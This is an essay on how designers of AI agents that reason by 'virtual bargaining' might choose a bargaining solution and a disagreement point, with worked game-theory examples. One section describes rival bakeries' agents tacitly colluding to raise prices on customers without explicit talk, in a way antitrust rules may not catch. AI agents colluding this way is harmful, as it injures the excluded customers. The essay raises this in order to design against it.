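# Choosing the bargaining solution and the disagreement point for AI agents that reason by virtual bargaining

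## Virtual bargaining and the choices it leaves open

Virtual bargaining is a way of deciding what to do when the results also depend on other people's choices. A person or AI agent works out what everyone concerned would agree to if they could negotiate, then carries out its part of that agreement without any actual negotiation. Psychologists developed the idea to explain how people coordinate. Some AI researchers now want AI systems to use it too, and it is an obvious candidate for agents that act for different people or organisations.

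Suppose a bakery and a florist on the same street each send a half-empty van to the same suburb every morning, and each leaves its delivery planning to an AI agent. Sharing one van would save both firms money, so both agents have a reason to cooperate, but they disagree about the terms. The firm that lends its van pays for the wear and the driver's time, the bread and the flowers can't both arrive first, and the firms have to divide the saving. Telling the agents to cooperate doesn't settle these terms. If each agent leaves its own van in the yard and counts on the other's, nothing gets delivered.

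Predicting each other doesn't help the agents much. The bakery's agent should send its van only if the florist's agent won't, but the florist's agent faces the same question about the bakery, and neither has a fixed plan for the other to predict. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. Here "the bakery drives" and "the florist drives" are both equilibria, so finding the equilibria doesn't settle which van should go.

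Chater, Zeitoun and Melkonyan (2022), in *The Paradox of Social Interaction*, describe the same problem at a restaurant table. Two diners must sit opposite each other, either in the two side chairs, which each have a partial view of the sea, or in the other two, where one has a full view and the other has none. They propose that each diner, instead of guessing what the other will do, asks what the two of them would agree on if they talked it over. Often the answer is obvious to both, so they can choose their seats without speaking. Good friends take the side seats, for example, while a new employee leaves the sea view to the chief executive.

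### From a theory of people to a proposal for machines

In *Virtual bargaining*, Misyak and Chater (2014) proposed the idea as a theory of how people make decisions that depend on each other. They contrasted it with team reasoning, an older theory in which people ask what would be best for the group, which they may measure by adding up everyone's payoffs. In one of their examples, two players choose A or B without talking. If both choose A, the first player gets 10 and the second gets 1. If both choose B, each gets 5, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Adding up the payoffs favours A, by 11 to 10. Misyak and Chater expect people to choose B, because both players know that the second would never accept such an unequal deal.

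That is an appeal to intuition, and it isn't quite self-evident, since a payoff of 1 is still better than nothing. Deriving B from the payoffs requires some view of how people bargain. Misyak and Chater "provisionally" took theirs from the mathematician John Nash, who scored each possible bargain by multiplying the parties' gains over what they would have without an agreement. If no agreement means a payoff of zero, B scores 25 and A scores 10. The 2014 paper also reports a first small experiment whose results fitted virtual bargaining better than the standard equilibrium. Eight years later, Chater and colleagues still used Nash's rule, but said that other theories of bargaining could replace it.

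Moral psychologists then took up the idea. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) argue that people sometimes use this kind of agreement-based reasoning to decide when breaking a rule is acceptable. *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain most moral thinking in the same way. Contractualism is the family of moral theories on which the right action is one that people would agree to under suitable conditions. Because nobody has time to negotiate everything, the paper proposes that people use rules and the weighing of consequences to approximate, with less effort, the agreement they would have reached. A published reply, *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), disputes that computing capacity alone determines which kind of moral thinking people use.

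In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply this account of human thinking to AI design. They propose that AI systems should approximate the agreements that rational parties would form. The system follows a rule in ordinary cases and simulates a negotiation in unusual, high-stakes ones. Simulation takes more computation but should come closer to the ideal agreement.

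Some of their test stories show why virtual bargaining is attractive. A stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property. In one version, Hank would earn less than twenty dollars for breaking all the windows in the house, and the ordinary rule against damaging other people's things gives the right answer. In another, he would earn more than a million dollars for sticking a few plastic forks in the lawn. Levine and colleagues reason that the neighbour would consent in this case, because the deal would benefit him as well.

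The language models in the experiment only had to answer yes or no, so nobody had to say how much of the million the neighbour should get. For an agent that has to settle terms, deciding that amount is most of the problem.

Agents should probably negotiate explicitly over a large contract, but they can't always do so. Sometimes the other party is absent. In one of the 2025 test cases, an AI agent has to decide whether to open a protected file that belongs to a research collaborator it can't contact. Chater (2023) points out in *How could we make a social robot?* that everyday interaction is too fast, and its small bargains too numerous, for explicit talk. Even explicit talk depends on unspoken agreement about what the words mean.

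### The bargaining problem

Economists usually describe a negotiation in terms of utilities, numbers that measure how good an outcome is for a party by that party's own standards. The bakery's utility is u₁ and the florist's is u₂. Every agreement the two firms could reach gives a pair (u₁, u₂), and S is the set of all such pairs. The disagreement point, d = (d₁, d₂), is the baseline for measuring the firms' gains, usually the utilities they get if they fail to agree. Together, S and d make up a bargaining problem. The bakery gains u₁ − d₁ from an agreement and the florist gains u₂ − d₂. A rational party would refuse an agreement that made its own gain negative.

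Some agreements in S are wasteful because another agreement in S would make one firm better off and the other no worse off. The remaining agreements form the Pareto frontier, along which more for the bakery always means less for the florist. Sensible negotiators should end up somewhere on the frontier, but it is difficult to determine which point they should choose.

A solution, in the economists' sense, is a rule that takes any S and d and picks an agreement. Four of them matter here.

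- The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, is the best agreement at which every party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had.
- The utilitarian solution is the agreement that maximises the sum of the utilities, u₁ + u₂.
- The egalitarian solution is the best agreement at which all parties gain equally over the disagreement point, so that u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂.

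(The Nash solution and the Nash equilibrium share an inventor and not much else. The equilibrium describes choices that nobody wants to change alone; the solution picks a bargain.)

Three of these rules depend on the gains over the disagreement point d, so changing d can change the agreement even when the possible agreements stay the same. The utilitarian sum does not depend on d unless the designer also rules out agreements that leave someone worse off than at d.

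### What a real negotiation would have supplied

If the owners of the bakery and the florist really negotiated, nobody would have to choose among these rules. The owners would make and reject offers, and whatever they signed would be the agreement. Nobody would have to choose the disagreement point either, because it would be whatever happened if one of them walked out for good.

When an agent only imagines the negotiation, someone has to supply the rule and the starting point. If the designer doesn't choose them openly, a phrase in the prompt, a setting in borrowed code, or the ideas of a fair deal that a language model absorbed from its training text will determine them by default. The review *Contractualist Moral Cognition* notes that people sometimes picture what the other parties would say, and often just behave as if they had negotiated. An AI agent could likewise simulate a conversation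 between the two owners or calculate an answer directly from their utilities, but the answer depends on the rule and the starting point either way.

According to Chater, a cognitive scientist can say that people mentally simulate bargaining and leave it to a colleague to explain how bargaining works, but an AI researcher who wants to build a machine that does the same has "a pressing need for a theory of bargaining".

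The 2025 proposal by Levine and colleagues does not fully settle either choice. Their formal statement uses the Nash product, with gains measured over a "non-cooperative baseline", but elsewhere they say that a party to a contract should expect to do better than with its "best outside option". These can differ. For the bakery, the non-cooperative baseline might be running its own half-empty van, while the best outside option might be sharing with the butcher next door. They also mention that a simple simulated negotiation might just maximise the parties' aggregate benefit, which sounds like the utilitarian solution. When they let a language model choose between following a rule and virtual bargaining, their instructions for the bargaining tell it to list the people involved and the possible actions, then simulate what rational actors "trying to maximize mutual benefit" would agree to. The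 instructions name no solution and don't specify what happens if the parties fail to agree.

Levine and colleagues present the Nash product as one option among several, and the omission probably did little harm in stories designed to have one clearly better answer. It would do more harm with two firms dividing a saving, where "mutual benefit" describes nearly every possible agreement.

*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* applies to virtual bargaining the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical social contract is "no contract at all". Since neither player has promised anything, it is unclear why either should act on the imagined bargain or expect the other to. For AI agents, the expectation could have another basis, for instance that both designers adopted the same published specification. Consent is harder to replace, because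 an owner whose agent imagined a deal has not agreed to it, as she would have by signing it, unless she approved the method beforehand. The terms are therefore only as defensible as the rule and the disagreement point that produced them.

The move from people to machines also changes what counts as a good answer. Chater and colleagues see the ability to handle unequal power as a strength of virtual bargaining. They imagine a gangster and his frightened side-kick with a valuable stolen watch. If the gangster hands the watch over, the side-kick assumes he is only meant to look at it and gives it back, but if the side-kick hands it over, the gangster keeps it. They don't need to negotiate because both know who would win. This seems right as a prediction of how the two would behave, but it is much less clear that an AI agent should treat the result as what the side-kick "would agree to" and act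 on it.

In their 2025 proposal, Levine and colleagues want agreements free of deception, manipulation and coercion, and they recommend contractualism partly because it keeps one party from imposing its view on the others. Ruling out coercion deals with the gangster, but not with a florist who is close to bankruptcy and needs the shared van far more than the bakery does. Nobody is coercing her, yet in a real negotiation she would very likely accept worse terms. Whether her agent and the bakery's should reproduce those terms is a moral question, and we can't answer it with a theory of how people actually bargain.

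### The designer's decisions

A designer who wants agents to reason by virtual bargaining has to make seven choices. They come in a rough order because the later choices usually depend on the earlier ones.

1. Who takes part in the imagined negotiation, and what can they agree to? The bakery's customers may have a claim to be at the table if sharing a van makes the bread late. Payments matter as well: Misyak and Chater note that players who can redistribute the proceeds afterwards, and trust each other to do so, will always go for the largest total.

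2. Which solution picks the agreement?

3. What is the disagreement point? Each firm running its own van is one candidate, and each firm's best alternative partner is another.

4. Do threats count? A threat is something a party would do after disagreement in order to worsen the other's position and so improve its own share. The bakery could park across the florist's loading bay every morning until it got its way, and the designer has to decide whether the imagined bakery may say so.

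5. Should the owners' unequal power shape the terms? Some of it may already have entered through the disagreement point. A bargaining weight, an exponent in the Nash product that gives one party a larger share, would add more.

6. How will two separately built agents arrive at the same agreement? Real negotiators end up with one text in front of them. Here there are two calculations, and if they use different rules, or information that only one side has, both vans may stay in the yard.

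7. How will anyone know that it works? One test is whether the agent actually computes the agreement that the designer specified. Another is whether the people affected would accept that agreement as a reasonable one, and an agent could easily pass the first test and fail the second.

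## Setting up the imagined negotiation: who takes part and what can be agreed

A court could enforce a contract about the vans signed by the owners of the bakery and the florist, but not a deal that their agents only imagined. The bakery's agent might send its van out on Monday and then find that the florist's agent won't return the favour on Tuesday. So before an agent can work out what the parties would agree to, its designer has to decide whether the imagined promises are binding or whether either side could break them.

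### Binding or breakable

The calculation is easy if promises are binding. The agent considers everything the parties could do together, picks an arrangement using the designer's chosen bargaining solution, and carries out its part. Levine and colleagues in effect assume binding promises in their proposal for AI, since their Nash product doesn't account for anyone breaking the arrangement.

Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater (2021), in *The Cognitive Foundations of Tacit Commitments*, reject the assumption that promises are binding. They imagine two farmers who need each other's help with the harvest. If promises were binding, working half the season on one farm and then half on the other would be as good as switching farms every day. Without binding promises, the farmer who helps first under the half-season plan could work for weeks and get nothing back. If they switch every day, a farmer who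 cheats can avoid at most one day's work.

With the vans, too, driving on alternate days is safer than driving for a month each, and paying after every delivery is safer than settling up at Christmas. An agent that imagined binding contracts would treat these arrangements as equivalent, and someone would eventually take advantage of it.

If the owners have authorised their agents to sign real contracts, the agents can reasonably imagine binding terms for anything a contract would cover. Otherwise, the better default is to assume that promises can be broken, though this requires a more complex calculation.

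### From worst payoffs to an agreement

*Collusion in Bertrand vs. Cournot Competition* (Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater, 2018) sets out a three-step procedure for bargaining over promises that either side could break. An agreement in this procedure is a pair of strategies, s₁ for the bakery and s₂ for the florist.

1. Find each party's worst payoff. The bakery takes it for granted that it will play s₁ itself, and considers two things the florist might do. She might keep the agreement and play s₂, or she might play r₂, the most profitable reply she has to s₁. The bakery's worst payoff is the lower of what it gets in these two cases: w₁(s₁, s₂) = min{u₁(s₁, s₂), u₁(s₁, r₂)}. If several replies are equally profitable for the florist, the bakery assumes that she isn't spiteful and picks the one that suits the bakery best.

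2. Discard every agreement in which one party could raise its own worst payoff by switching to another strategy while the other's part stays as it is. The agreements that survive are the feasible agreements. This is the ordinary test for a Nash equilibrium, applied to worst payoffs instead of payoffs. Every Nash equilibrium passes it, and in many games so do agreements that pay both parties more.

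3. Choose among the feasible agreements with the Nash solution, again using worst payoffs. Each party's baseline is the lowest worst payoff it gets in any feasible agreement, a choice that Neudert (2020), in *Virtual Bargaining: A new Disagreement Point and Interpretation*, calls implausible. The winner is the virtual bargaining equilibrium.

Suppose a game has three feasible agreements, with worst payoffs of (2, 2), (7, 9) and (8, 8). The baseline is 2 for each party. The products of the gains are 0 × 0 = 0, 5 × 7 = 35 and 6 × 6 = 36, so the parties settle on (8, 8). A designer who prefers a different solution can replace Nash's with it in the last step without changing the rest of the procedure.

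By design, each party judges an agreement by the worse of two cases, however unlikely that case is. This suits a party that has no idea whether the other will keep its word, but Melkonyan and colleagues concede that the procedure "may seem excessively pessimistic" and leave a version with probabilities to future work. That version would probably suit an agent with two years of records showing that the florist always turns up.

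Each party also doubts the other's word but never its own. This asymmetry makes some sense because the bakery can decide whether its own van will go out, and an AI agent's designer can build that decision into the agent.

### A worked example

Melkonyan and colleagues (2018) illustrate the procedure with a game in which two players each choose H, L or N. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one player's payoffs.

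| | Other player chooses H | Other player chooses L | Other player chooses N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from choosing H | 60 | 33 | −10 |
| Payoff from choosing L | 62 | 36 | −6 |
| Payoff from choosing N | 61 | 40 | 0 |

L gives a player more than H whatever the other player does, so a conventional game theorist would rule out H. Once H is ruled out, N always gives more than L. That leaves both players choosing N, the only Nash equilibrium, where they get nothing although they could have had 60 each.

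Virtual bargainers first consider what they could promise each other. Suppose both promise to play H. If one cheats, the best reply to H is L, which leaves the honest player with 33. This worst payoff is well above 0, and neither L nor N has a better one. But both playing H narrowly fails the test for a feasible agreement, because a player can raise the worst payoff slightly by choosing at random.

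Suppose a player chooses H with probability 6/7 and N with probability 1/7. L and N are then tied as the other player's best replies. Assuming nobody is spiteful, the other player picks L. The first player then gets 33 with probability 6/7 and 40 with probability 1/7, an average of 34. If the first player chose N any more often, the other player would switch to N and the first player's average would drop below zero.

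If both players adopt this mixture, neither can improve on 34, so the agreement is feasible. The only other feasible agreement is for both to play N, which has worst payoffs of 0. The product of the gains is 34 × 34 for the mixture and 0 for the other agreement, so the mixture is the virtual bargaining equilibrium. If both players keep to it, they average about 50.3 each.

The figure of 34 depends heavily on how the other player breaks the tie between L and N. If she chose N out of spite or by accident, the first player would average about −8.6. A cautious designer can avoid the problem by having the agent play H slightly more often than six times in seven, which makes L strictly the better reply and keeps the worst payoff only slightly below 34.

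### How much a cheat could take

Virtual bargaining works best where cheating hurts the honest party only a little. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a whole number of dollars from 1 to 100. Both receive the lower amount, and then whoever named the higher one pays $2 to the other. A player who names $99 against $100 gets $101, so each has a reason to undercut the other until both name $1, which is the only Nash equilibrium.

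Now suppose the players agree to name $100 each. The most profitable way to cheat is to name $99, which leaves the honest player with $97. Agreeing on $99 would be worse for the honest player, because a cheat would then name $98 and leave them with $96. By this reasoning the players should agree on $100, and Melkonyan and colleagues point out that people in experiments often reach high payoffs.

However, a random mixture can disqualify $100 with $100, just as one disqualified H with H in the earlier game. A player who names $100 seven times in ten and $98 the rest of the time still faces $99 as the best reply, but her worst payoff rises to $97.90. The result therefore holds only if the players must name a definite sum. A designer who adopts this theory should state whether the agents may randomise.

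In Melkonyan and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 7 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses 10 and the other loses nothing. The worst payoff from agreeing to cooperate is −10, and the worst payoff from defecting is −7. Either player can improve their worst payoff by defecting, so mutual cooperation isn't a feasible agreement. If the game is played only once, virtual bargainers both defect, as conventional game theory predicts.

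This seriously limits virtual bargaining as a way to make AI agents cooperate in general. People sometimes cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas in the laboratory, and the formal theory doesn't explain why. But an owner might object if her agent cooperated anyway and lost 10 on her behalf. If both owners want cooperation in a one-off deal of this kind, they need something outside the theory, such as a contract that a court would enforce.

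### When the parties deal with each other repeatedly

Repetition helps virtual bargainers more than it helps conventional players. Suppose the two parties play the Prisoner's Dilemma n times and both know n. Conventional players reason by backward induction. They expect to defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Virtual bargainers can agree to cooperate in every round and to defect for good as soon as the other defects. The most profitable way to exploit someone who keeps this agreement is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. The player who keeps the agreement loses 1 in each of the first n − 1 rounds and 10 in the last, so their worst payoff is −(n + 9). Constant defection gives −7n. Over ten rounds, the agreement's worst payoff is −19, compared with −70 for constant defection. Even over two rounds, it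 is −11, compared with −14.

The number of rounds needed depends on the payoffs. If cheating cost the victim 100 instead of 10, cooperation would beat constant defection only in games of 17 rounds or more. (The proof considers only players who don't randomise, so the caveat about the Traveler's Dilemma applies here too.)

Melkonyan and colleagues also adapt the game so that the players lose less in total when one cooperates and the other defects than when both cooperate. This fairly closely resembles the van problem, where one van is enough and sending two wastes fuel. If both players cooperate in both of two rounds, each loses 12. If they take turns cooperating, each loses 10. In longer games, virtual bargainers alternate every round, because longer turns would leave one player more exposed. The theory doesn't determine who goes first.

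The Centipede game shows the same logic without any possibility of punishment. It starts with two piles of money, $1 and $4, and two players alternate for up to six moves. On each move, a player can take the larger pile, which ends the game and leaves the smaller pile to the other player, or pass, which doubles both piles. By backward induction, the first player takes the $4 at once, leaving $1 for the second.

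If they agree to pass every time, the first player ends up with $256 and the second with $64. The second player does best by breaking the agreement on the last move, taking $128 and leaving $32. The first player can't gain by cheating. Their worst payoffs are therefore $32 and $64, far above $4 and $1. The first player could try to protect himself by planning to take the money on his last move, but the second player's best reply would be to take it one move earlier, leaving him only $8. Passing to the end is the virtual bargaining equilibrium. In experiments people often pass for much of the game, but the theory goes further and predicts that the second player will accept $64 instead of taking $128 because she is keeping to the agreement.

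These agreements hold only if the parties settle the whole course of play at the start. Melkonyan and colleagues also consider parties who strike a fresh imaginary bargain at every step, and find that bargaining again undoes the agreement. In the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the parties face a one-shot game, so their fresh bargain is to defect. Knowing that, they also agree to defect in the round before, and so on back to the first round. In the Centipede game, the first player takes the $4. Deals that rely on a threat collapse in the same way, as in their example of a petrol station attendant who would fight a customer for refusing to pay.

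An AI agent that works out its next move from scratch at every step would be doing this. It could avoid the problem without storing a complete plan if, at each step, it did what the parties would have agreed for that situation before they started. The other agent also has to know that it reasons this way, or the promise won't influence anybody. And the designer has to allow for real surprises. The bakery's agent should be free to reconsider if the van breaks down, but not just because it's the last day and it no longer needs the other party.

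### Customers and other absent parties

So far, only the two owners have taken part in the imagined negotiation. The 2018 paper shows why that can be a problem. Its main result is that virtual bargaining lets rival firms raise prices without speaking to each other.

Suppose two rival bakeries each set a price, and bread costs nothing to make. In the model of Melkonyan and colleagues, a bakery that charges p₁ while its rival charges p₂ sells a − bp₁ + cp₂ loaves. Economists call this Bertrand competition. With a = 42, b = 2 and c = 1, the formulas in the paper give these results:

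| | Price | Loaves sold by each | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 14 | 28 | 392 |
| Virtual bargaining equilibrium | 15 | 27 | 405 |
| Highest joint profit | 21 | 21 | 441 |

The bakeries can agree on a price of 15 because a bakery that charges it earns more than in the Nash equilibrium even if its rival cheats. The rival's most profitable reply is only slightly lower, at 14.25, and the honest bakery then earns 393.75. A price of 21 is too risky because the rival would reply with 15.75, and the honest bakery would earn only 330.75.

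The price rise here is about 7 per cent. It grows as the two products become closer substitutes, and in this model it can approach 50 per cent.

When firms choose quantities instead of prices (Cournot competition), virtual bargaining leads to the ordinary Nash equilibrium. A bakery that bakes less to keep prices up leaves room for its rival to bake more, so its worst-case payoff from restraint is poor. This assumes the firms have equal bargaining power, and the result could differ if they don't. The difference between price and quantity competition fits experimental markets, where collusion is more common when participants set prices. But the result comes from a simple model, so it is weak evidence of how often AI agents would collude in practice.

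Repetition makes matters worse for customers. If the bakeries set prices every day for a known number of days, virtual bargainers can sustain a price of 21, which maximizes their joint profit. If they renegotiate continually, they still charge 15. Continual renegotiation destroyed cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it doesn't prevent this kind of collusion.

Neither bakery's agent has malfunctioned. Each has found an agreement that is good for its owner and the other bakery, but the imagined negotiation left out the customers who pay for it. The choice of who takes part can thus determine whether virtual bargaining leads to cooperation or price-fixing. Authorities may find it hard to act against such price-fixing, because antitrust cases typically need evidence of explicit discussion between competitors.

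### Ways of including outsiders

The obvious remedy is to include everyone affected in the imagined negotiation. Levine and colleagues do this in principle, since their Nash product has a factor for each affected party. If the baseline is the competitive price of 14, any increase makes the customers' gain negative, so the customers would refuse it and the bakeries could not agree on 15.

Everyone who takes part in the imagined negotiation can therefore veto an agreement, and that is often too much power. Even a neighbour whom the shared van wakes at five in the morning would have a veto. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) gives a starker example. A self-driving car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and get scratched. The pedestrian has an overwhelming reason to favour swerving, and the car's owner has a weak reason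 to oppose it. A procedure that accepts only what both parties accept might support neither action.

The number of seats also affects the division. Suppose the two firms and ten customers have £300 to divide, everyone gets nothing if they fail to agree, and everyone's utility is the money they receive. If the customers share one seat, the Nash solution gives £100 to each firm and £100 to the customers together. If each customer has a seat, each of the twelve parties gets £25, and the customers' total rises to £250. The designer has to decide whether to count customers singly or as a group, because the Nash product does not determine this.

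Adding parties also increases the amount of calculation. With two parties, each party's worst payoff is the lower of two cases. With more, a party has to consider every combination of the others who might break the agreement, and Melkonyan and colleagues calculate that n parties produce 2ⁿ⁻¹ cases. For twelve parties, that is 2,048 cases for each party and each possible agreement. Asking a language model to simulate the negotiation avoids this calculation but still takes computation. In the experiment by Levine and colleagues, simulated bargaining was the most accurate of the methods they tried and used the most text.

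The agent also has to identify everyone affected. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. and a New Year's Eve party whose hosts have invited all the affected neighbours. An agent could reasonably treat the party as an exception to the ban if it knows that every neighbour consents, but not if it has overlooked the couple with a new baby.

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues suggest a way to include everyone without giving everyone a veto. They build on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that an action is permissible if one can justify it by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Their agent lists each affected person's reasons for and against an action, weights them, drops those below a threshold, and follows the strongest one left. It never adds reasons together, because Scanlon holds that an objection must come from one person on that person's own behalf.

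In their worked example, a household robot knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell that person's partner. The smoker's interest in privacy has a weight of 3 and the partner's interest in making informed choices has a weight of 2, so the robot keeps quiet.

This deals sensibly with the pedestrian and the scratched car. It would probably do badly with the bakeries, because each customer loses only a few pence on a loaf, each owner gains a good deal, and ten thousand small objections together count for no more than a single one. The customers would need a stronger individual complaint, such as that the bakeries had treated them unfairly.

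The paper also mentions other drawbacks. People could exaggerate their weights to win arguments. An owner who told her agent that everything mattered enormously to her, for example, would do very well. The computation is hard in the general case. The agent can also consider only the values on a list it is given, so it overlooks any interest missing from the list, even if the person who holds it takes part in the negotiation.

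A simpler approach is to include only the owners in the negotiation and restrict what they may agree to. Levine and colleagues argue that no owner should be able to steer an agent into severely or permanently harming other people, or into preventing other people's agents from achieving their goals. A limit on severe harm wouldn't stop a 7 per cent rise in the price of bread. To prevent that, the designer needs a specific rule, such as a ban on treating a competitor's prices as part of any agreement. Rules like this take almost no effort to apply, but somebody has to think of them beforehand.

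Designers can also run some of the negotiations in advance. Levine and colleagues suggest having several AI systems argue on behalf of different stakeholders and letting a committee of people accept or reject the bargains they reach. Developers could then train the agent on the accepted bargains, so that it wouldn't need to simulate a negotiation among many parties every morning. The customers' protection would then depend on who sat on the committee.

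A mixture would probably work for the two vans. The designer could include the bakery and the florist in the negotiation, rule out any agreement about retail prices, and also include anyone who stands to lose something definite, such as a café that needs its bread before it opens. The neighbour who wakes at five is a harder case, because including him lets him block the whole arrangement, while leaving him out means his sleep isn't considered at all.

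## Choosing between the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and utilitarian solutions

Once the designer has decided who takes part in the imagined negotiation and what they can agree to, the agent still needs a rule for picking one agreement. The differences between rules are easier to see in an example with only one thing to divide than in the case of the two vans, where the firms bargain over wear, delivery times and money all at once.

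Suppose two AI agents have to divide 100 machine hours between their owners, A and B. A gets 1 unit of utility from each hour. B gets 0.5 units from each hour and has work for at most 80 hours. If the agents fail to agree, neither owner gets any hours, so the disagreement point is (0, 0).

Each unit of utility takes one hour if it goes to A and two hours if it goes to B. The Pareto frontier is the line uA + 2uB = 100, where the owners use every hour and uB is at most 40. The agents may also draw lots between two agreements. Such a lottery counts as an agreement, and each owner's utility from it is the average.

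### Four answers to the same problem

With the disagreement point at (0, 0), the gains equal the utilities, so the Nash solution maximises uA × uB. On the frontier, uA = 100 − 2uB, so the product is 100uB − 2uB². The product is highest, at 1,250, when uB = 25 and uA = 50, which gives each owner 50 hours.

For the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the agent first finds the most each owner could get, which is 100 for A and 40 for B. It then gives each owner the same fraction t of their maximum. Putting uA = 100t and uB = 40t into the frontier gives 100t + 80t = 100, so t = 5/9. A gets 55.6 and B gets 22.2.

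The egalitarian solution gives both owners the same gain u, so u + 2u = 100 and each owner gets 33.3. B's gain takes twice as many hours as A's.

On the frontier, the utilitarian sum uA + uB equals 100 − uB, which falls as uB rises. The utilitarian solution therefore gives all 100 hours to A and none to B.

| Solution | Formula, with disagreement point d | Utilities (A, B) | Hours (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
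| Nash | maximise (uA − dA)(uB − dB) | (50, 25) | 50, 50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | largest equal fraction of each party's maximum gain | (55.6, 22.2) | 55.6, 44.4 |
| Egalitarian | largest equal gain, uA − dA = uB − dB | (33.3, 33.3) | 33.3, 66.7 |
| Utilitarian | maximise uA + uB | (100, 0) | 100, 0 |

So B's share of the machine ranges from nothing to two thirds, with the same owners, the same machine and the same disagreement point.

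With two parties, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both guarantee each party at least half of the largest gain it could have had. Here the Nash solution gives A exactly half, while the egalitarian solution gives A only a third and the utilitarian solution gives B no gain.

### What the axioms require of an agent

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) derived the product from axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet. He imagined two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences, and proved that only one rule meets all the axioms. In modern terms, there are four axioms.

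- Efficiency: the agent never settles on an agreement when another one would make both owners better off. It doesn't leave the machine idle while both have work for it.
- Symmetry: if the owners' positions are interchangeable, they get equal utility. An agent can't favour its own owner, or whichever owner bought the machine, unless the difference already appears in the possible agreements or the disagreement point.
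- Scale invariance: the agreement stays the same if someone rewrites one owner's utility in a different unit or counts it from a different zero.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the agent would pick an agreement from a long list, it also picks that agreement from any shorter list that still contains it.

The machine example shows how these conditions lead to the product. By scale invariance, the agent may divide A's utility by 50 and B's by 25, which turns the frontier into x + y = 2. If B could use all 100 hours, the owners' positions would be interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each would get 1, which is 50 hours. B can actually use only 80 hours, but that limit just removes agreements that give B more than 80. The equal split is still available, so by independence it remains the answer. Nash's general proof is similar. He rescales the utilities so that the highest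 product lies at (1, 1), encloses the real set of agreements in a larger symmetric one, and removes the extra agreements.

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) also derived a unique solution from four axioms. They kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, and replaced independence with monotonicity. Roughly, monotonicity means that if B could have more at every level of utility A might demand, B shouldn't end up with less.

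### Independence against monotonicity

Suppose B has less work than before and can use at most 60 hours. Under the Nash solution nothing changes, because the 50 hours B was getting are still within its limit. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, B's share falls from 44.4 hours to 37.5 because its maximum payoff falls from 40 to 30.

Nash defended independence by arguing that if two rational people would agree on some bargain out of a large set, they should also be willing to agree beforehand to ignore some of the bargains they wouldn't choose. That leaves a smaller set, which should therefore have the same solution. On this view, it would be odd for B to lose six or seven hours because it can no longer get 80, which it wouldn't have got anyway.

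The opposing intuition is that people judge a bargain partly by what they gave up. An owner who could have used the whole machine gives up more by settling for half than one who could only have used 60 hours. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, note that critics have attacked independence since the 1950s, and repeat the suspicion that economists adopted the Nash solution mainly because it is easy to calculate.

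For AI agents, a better argument for independence is that they rarely have the full set of possible agreements. An agent more likely lists a dozen candidates and compares them. It can find the Nash solution as long as that agreement is on its list. To find the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, it also needs the best possible agreement for each owner, including extreme ones that nobody would choose, and the answer changes if it leaves one out.

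However, independence has a drawback. Suppose the machine's maker releases software that can run a single job for both owners at once, with results worth 90 to A and 23 to B. All the old agreements are still possible, and the agents can draw lots between them and the joint job. For almost any amount that A gets, B can now get more than before. If A gets 50, for instance, B can get 32.7 instead of 25.

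Under the Nash solution, B's utility nevertheless falls from 25 to 23. The solution selects the joint job because its product, 90 × 23 = 2,070, is the highest of any agreement. The product rises whenever one party's gain is large enough in proportion to the other's loss, and here A's utility rises by 80 per cent while B's falls by 8 per cent.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't do this. The owners' maximums are still 100 and 40, and the largest fraction of their maximums that both can get rises from 55.6 to 69.8 per cent, so A gets 69.8 and B gets 27.9. In a similar case from Kapeller and Steinerberger, extra options move the Nash solution from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65), while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't change.

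This would matter in practice if B had a say in whether to install the software. With agents that use the Nash solution, B would have a reason to block an improvement that could have helped both owners.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can still leave an owner worse off when new agreements become possible. Suppose there is no joint job, but A finds a new job that takes all 100 hours and is worth 150. Again, every old agreement is still possible. But A's maximum utility has risen, which entitles A to more, so B's utility under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution falls from 22.2 to 21.4. Under the egalitarian solution, each owner's utility rises from 33.3 to 35.3.

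Kalai characterised the egalitarian solution and its unequal variants in 1977. Under the egalitarian solution, no party loses when more agreements become possible. It also satisfies independence, but gives up scale invariance to get both properties. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains that no solution that meets the other standard conditions can be both independent and monotonic, so a designer who wants both has to drop another condition.

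The egalitarian solution can also waste machine time. If B could use only 40 hours, its utility would never exceed 20, so the best equal agreement would give each agent a utility of 20. A would get 20 hours and B would get 40, leaving the machine idle for the other 40 hours even though A has work for it. A designer can fix this by adding a second step that allocates the remaining hours without lowering either agent's utility, which would raise A's utility to 60.

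| | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | Yes | Yes, with two parties | Not always | Yes |
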